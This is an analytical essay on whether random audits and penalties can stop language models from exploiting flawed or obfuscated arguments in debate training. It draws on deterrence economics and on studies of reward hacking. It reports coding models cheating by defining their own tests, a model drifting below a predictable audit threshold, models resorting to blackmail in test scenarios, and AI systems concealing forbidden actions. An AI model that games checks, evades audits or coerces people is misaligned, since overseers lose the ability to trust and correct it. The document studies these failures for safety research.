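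*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* trains the auditor alongside the system it audits, because a fixed auditor has fixed weaknesses that the system can exploit. This should help with plain flaws that change form, but an auditor improves only if it gets feedback on the flaws it misses. With an audit probability of α = 0.1 and a detection probability of δ = 0.001, a million obfuscated arguments would give the auditor about 100 detections to learn from and nearly 100,000 misses that look like correct acquittals.

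Economists disagree about how avoidance should affect the size of fines. Tabbach, in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, questions the argument against maximal sanctions, and adds that the cost of hiding can replace punishments that cost society more, such as prison. Langlais, in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, finds that the maximal fine is always efficient if offenders' efforts to hide respond more to the frequency of sanctions than to their severity. These disputes are about which policy costs society least, whereas the developer mainly wants to know whether flawed arguments stop. Langlais also finds that more repressive policies can lead to fewer arrests, so the number of people caught is a poor guide to the amount of crime.

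### Frequent mild audits against rare severe ones

Two experiments published in October 2026 added random audits to the training of language models. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested Becker's claim that frequency and severity are interchangeable. They trained a small model to score well with a reward model, a second AI system that scores answers in place of a person. The small model learned to earn higher scores than its answers deserved. Wang and colleagues estimated true quality using the average score from two much better reward models.

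In an audit, the better score replaced the ordinary one. If the ordinary score was too high by more than a set tolerance, the model also received a penalty proportional to the excess. Wang and colleagues varied the audit probability and the penalty together so that their product stayed at 1. They then had other AI models compare the final answers with those from before this training.

| Share of answers audited | Size of the fine | Win rate against the starting model |
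|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| All | No fine | 75.7% |

Under Becker's theory, the three middle rows should have equal win rates, but the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in audit probability (95 percent interval 1.6 to 6.5 points). Most of the increase came between audit probabilities of 2 and 5 percent. Rare audits with severe penalties produced a win rate only slightly higher than no audits.

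Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise. With 2 percent audits, a few heavily penalized answers dominated each update. The strongest push against any single answer was −28.7, compared with −7.5 at 20 percent and −1.3 without audits. A run included about 307,000 answers, so 2 percent audits examined about 6,000 of them. If only one flawed argument in 10,000 were penalized, a run of that length would contain about 30 penalties, and each would have to be far larger. The experiment did not test penalties nearly that rare, but its results suggest that making penalties very large is unlikely to make up for applying them very rarely.

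The experiment also tested whether the model learned to evade audits. In one version, the developer audited an answer whenever two reward models disagreed about it by more than a threshold. During training, 3.7 percent more answers than expected fell just below that threshold, compared with 0.1 percent under random audits. The confidence interval for the difference just includes zero, and the total number of audits rose, so the model was not avoiding audits on a large scale. The result is at most a first sign that a model can learn to avoid predictable audits.

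Another result shows that a flaw doesn't spread merely because nobody penalises it. In Wang and colleagues' training runs without audits, the reward models failed to penalise either agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion or inventing details about nonexistent laws, novels and towns. One reward model gave higher scores to confident inventions than to honest uncertainty, and models trained on it invented details in 97 to 100 percent of tests, up from 83 and 95 percent. Neither reward model gave higher scores for agreeing with a wrong suggestion, and the models did so about as often as before. Obfuscated arguments are more like the inventions, because a debater uses them to win debates it would otherwise lose.

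### Which answers to audit

Li, Wang and colleagues studied coding models that learn to cheat on the tests. In one setting, the program could define its own test function, which the grader then ran. A stronger check, such as the problem's real tests, exposed the cheating, but in the experiment the developer could run it on only some of the answers that passed. The models were already cheating in about a quarter of their answers when training began.

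Training used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average and discourages those below it. A cheating answer that passes is therefore reinforced most when few others in its group pass. In a group of 16, the reinforcement is +3.75 for a lone passing answer, compared with +0.97 for each answer when eight pass.

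Li, Wang and colleagues therefore audited the groups with the fewest passing answers first. They checked a third of all passing answers on the coding problems and gave detected cheats a score as far below an ordinary failure as a pass was above it. Cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they audited groups in random order, with the same penalty and audit share, cheating remained at 36 to 52 percent, compared with 53 percent without audits.

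The size of the penalty mattered too. In three further runs, the researchers checked every passing answer but gave detected cheats the same score as ordinary failures. Cheating still made up 1 to 21 percent of answers at the end. This scoring removes the reward for cheating but doesn't discourage it, because a detected cheat scores no worse than an honest failure.

When the audit share fell to a tenth, even the better targeting failed, and cheating ended at 40 and 45 percent in two runs. A much heavier penalty helped only for a while. Cheating dropped to 2 percent about halfway through training, climbed to 10 percent by the end and reached 45 percent soon after the researchers extended the run. The curve resembles the one from the earlier model of plain and obfuscated flaws, but here cheating returned because the audits examined too few of the cheats, even though they could recognise every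 one.

These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who found random audits about as effective per audit as targeted ones, but the two teams chose their targets differently. One audited answers on which two reward models disagreed, and the other audited answers where an undetected cheat would gain the most. In debate, the second approach would mean auditing questions on which only a few of the debater's attempts won.

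### A cap on what one penalty can do

GRPO often includes a further step, normalisation, which divides each answer's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. Normalisation keeps updates at a similar size from one problem to the next. Li, Wang and colleagues prove that it also limits the effect of any penalty. In a group of K answers, the push against a single answer can never be stronger than

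−(K − 1)/√K.

The reason is that a huge penalty also widens the spread of scores. Suppose one of K answers scores −R, where R is very large, and the others score close to zero. The group average is about −R/K, so the penalised answer is about R(K − 1)/K below it. The standard deviation is about R/√K. Dividing the penalised answer's distance from the average by the standard deviation cancels R. The result is limited to −3.75 with 16 answers and about −2.5 with eight, however large the penalty is.

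When detections are rare, the formula F ≥ G/(αδ) fails because, under this cap, no value of F can offset the positive pushes that flawed arguments get when they escape. In a group of 16 arguments where eight have obfuscated flaws and win while eight are honest and lose, each flawed argument gets a push of about +0.97. If audits catch one flawed argument in 10,000, that one gets a push no stronger than −3.75, while the other 9,999 escape and nearly all get about +0.97.

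A very large penalty also pushes up every other answer in the group by about +1/√K, or +0.25 in a group of 16. Flawed arguments that escaped detection get nearly the same push as honest ones, so the penalty does almost nothing to separate them.

A developer can switch normalisation off, as Wang and colleagues did, but then a few very large penalties dominate the updates they appear in. Training set-ups often also limit the size of each update, which again caps a penalty's effect.

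The standard statistical correction for checking only a sample is to multiply each finding by the inverse of the audit probability. On average, this reproduces the effect of auditing everything. Li, Wang and colleagues tried two versions, and both suppressed cheating. But on an arithmetic task with an audit share of 28 percent, and so a scaling factor of only about 3.6, the resulting models' accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than that of models trained with the researchers' own method. Control runs pointed to noise and the way the corrections had spread the audits as the causes.

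This correction makes up for a low α, which the developer knows because they choose it. It doesn't make up for a low δ, because at best it imitates auditing every debate, which would still miss some flaws. Scaling by 1/δ as well would require the developer to know δ for each kind of flaw, and would multiply the noise by far more than 3.6.

Neither experiment tested what happens when an audit examines a flawed answer and misses the flaw. Wang and colleagues' audits used the same score that defined true quality, and Li, Wang and colleagues assumed that the stronger check was reliable, so δ was close to 1 and φ close to 0 in both. Li, Wang and colleagues expect that a check "with blind spots would push the policy toward them". Testing this would require two kinds of cheating, only one of which the check could recognise.

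### Whether penalties could teach general honesty

So far the debater has learned about each kind of flaw separately, but it might instead draw a broader lesson from its penalties, such as never to argue for an answer it believes is false. That lesson would cover obfuscated arguments too, since the debater knows their conclusions are wrong. Penalties for plain flaws could then reduce obfuscation even if audits never detected an obfuscated flaw.

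The penalties could teach a debater to be honest in general or only to avoid the flaws that auditors find. Both lessons fit the penalties equally well, but the narrower one fits the rewards better, because whenever an obfuscated argument wins, training reinforces behavior that violates general honesty but not the narrower rule.

Some evidence suggests that training against one set of failures can also reduce others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception. The best methods also improved behaviour on a test that the agents had not trained on and in longer conversational audits. But public tests can already measure these failures. The paper contrasts them with tasks such as scalable oversight, where human judgement is less reliable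 and errors can pass undetected. It is encouraging that honesty carried over from some measurable cases to others, but this doesn't show that it would carry over to flaws that nobody can find.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly on older versions of Anthropic's Claude, using fictional scenarios where the model could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the training examples also included the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with more examples it fell to about 1 percent.

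Training on scenarios like those in the test improved the model's results on it but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general". Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than later models without it.

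Other material did better. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which it advised people facing ethical dilemmas but faced none itself. This matched the best results on the test with about 1/28 as much text, and the model did better in a broader assessment. Documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems helped too. Most of these experiments used written examples for training, but Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from using the same scenarios in reinforcement learning.

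A penalty for a detected flaw resembles the least successful of these methods because it marks one argument as unacceptable without explaining why. A developer who wants a debater to be honest in general would probably do better to teach honesty separately, explaining why a debater should not defend an answer it believes is false, and to use audits as a supplement.

Even then, the lesson would have to survive debate training. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, but they concluded that this later training had not encouraged the misbehaviour in the first place. Debate training would encourage obfuscation every time an obfuscated argument won. In the simple model with a penalty of 10, suppose lessons in honesty cut the initial frequency of obfuscated arguments from one in a thousand to one in a million. This would delay their takeover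 by only about 28 rounds. To prevent it, the lessons would have to stop the debater from trying such arguments at all, or the developer would have to repeat the lessons throughout training.

Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions AI systems that tried to cover up forbidden actions, and newer models that can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves auditors less reasoning to read.

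Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. These could help with obfuscated arguments, because an auditor who could reliably detect that a debater disbelieves its own answer would not need to search the argument for the flaw. But the developer would have to be careful about using the results to set penalties, because training would then favour debaters whose disbelief the method missed.
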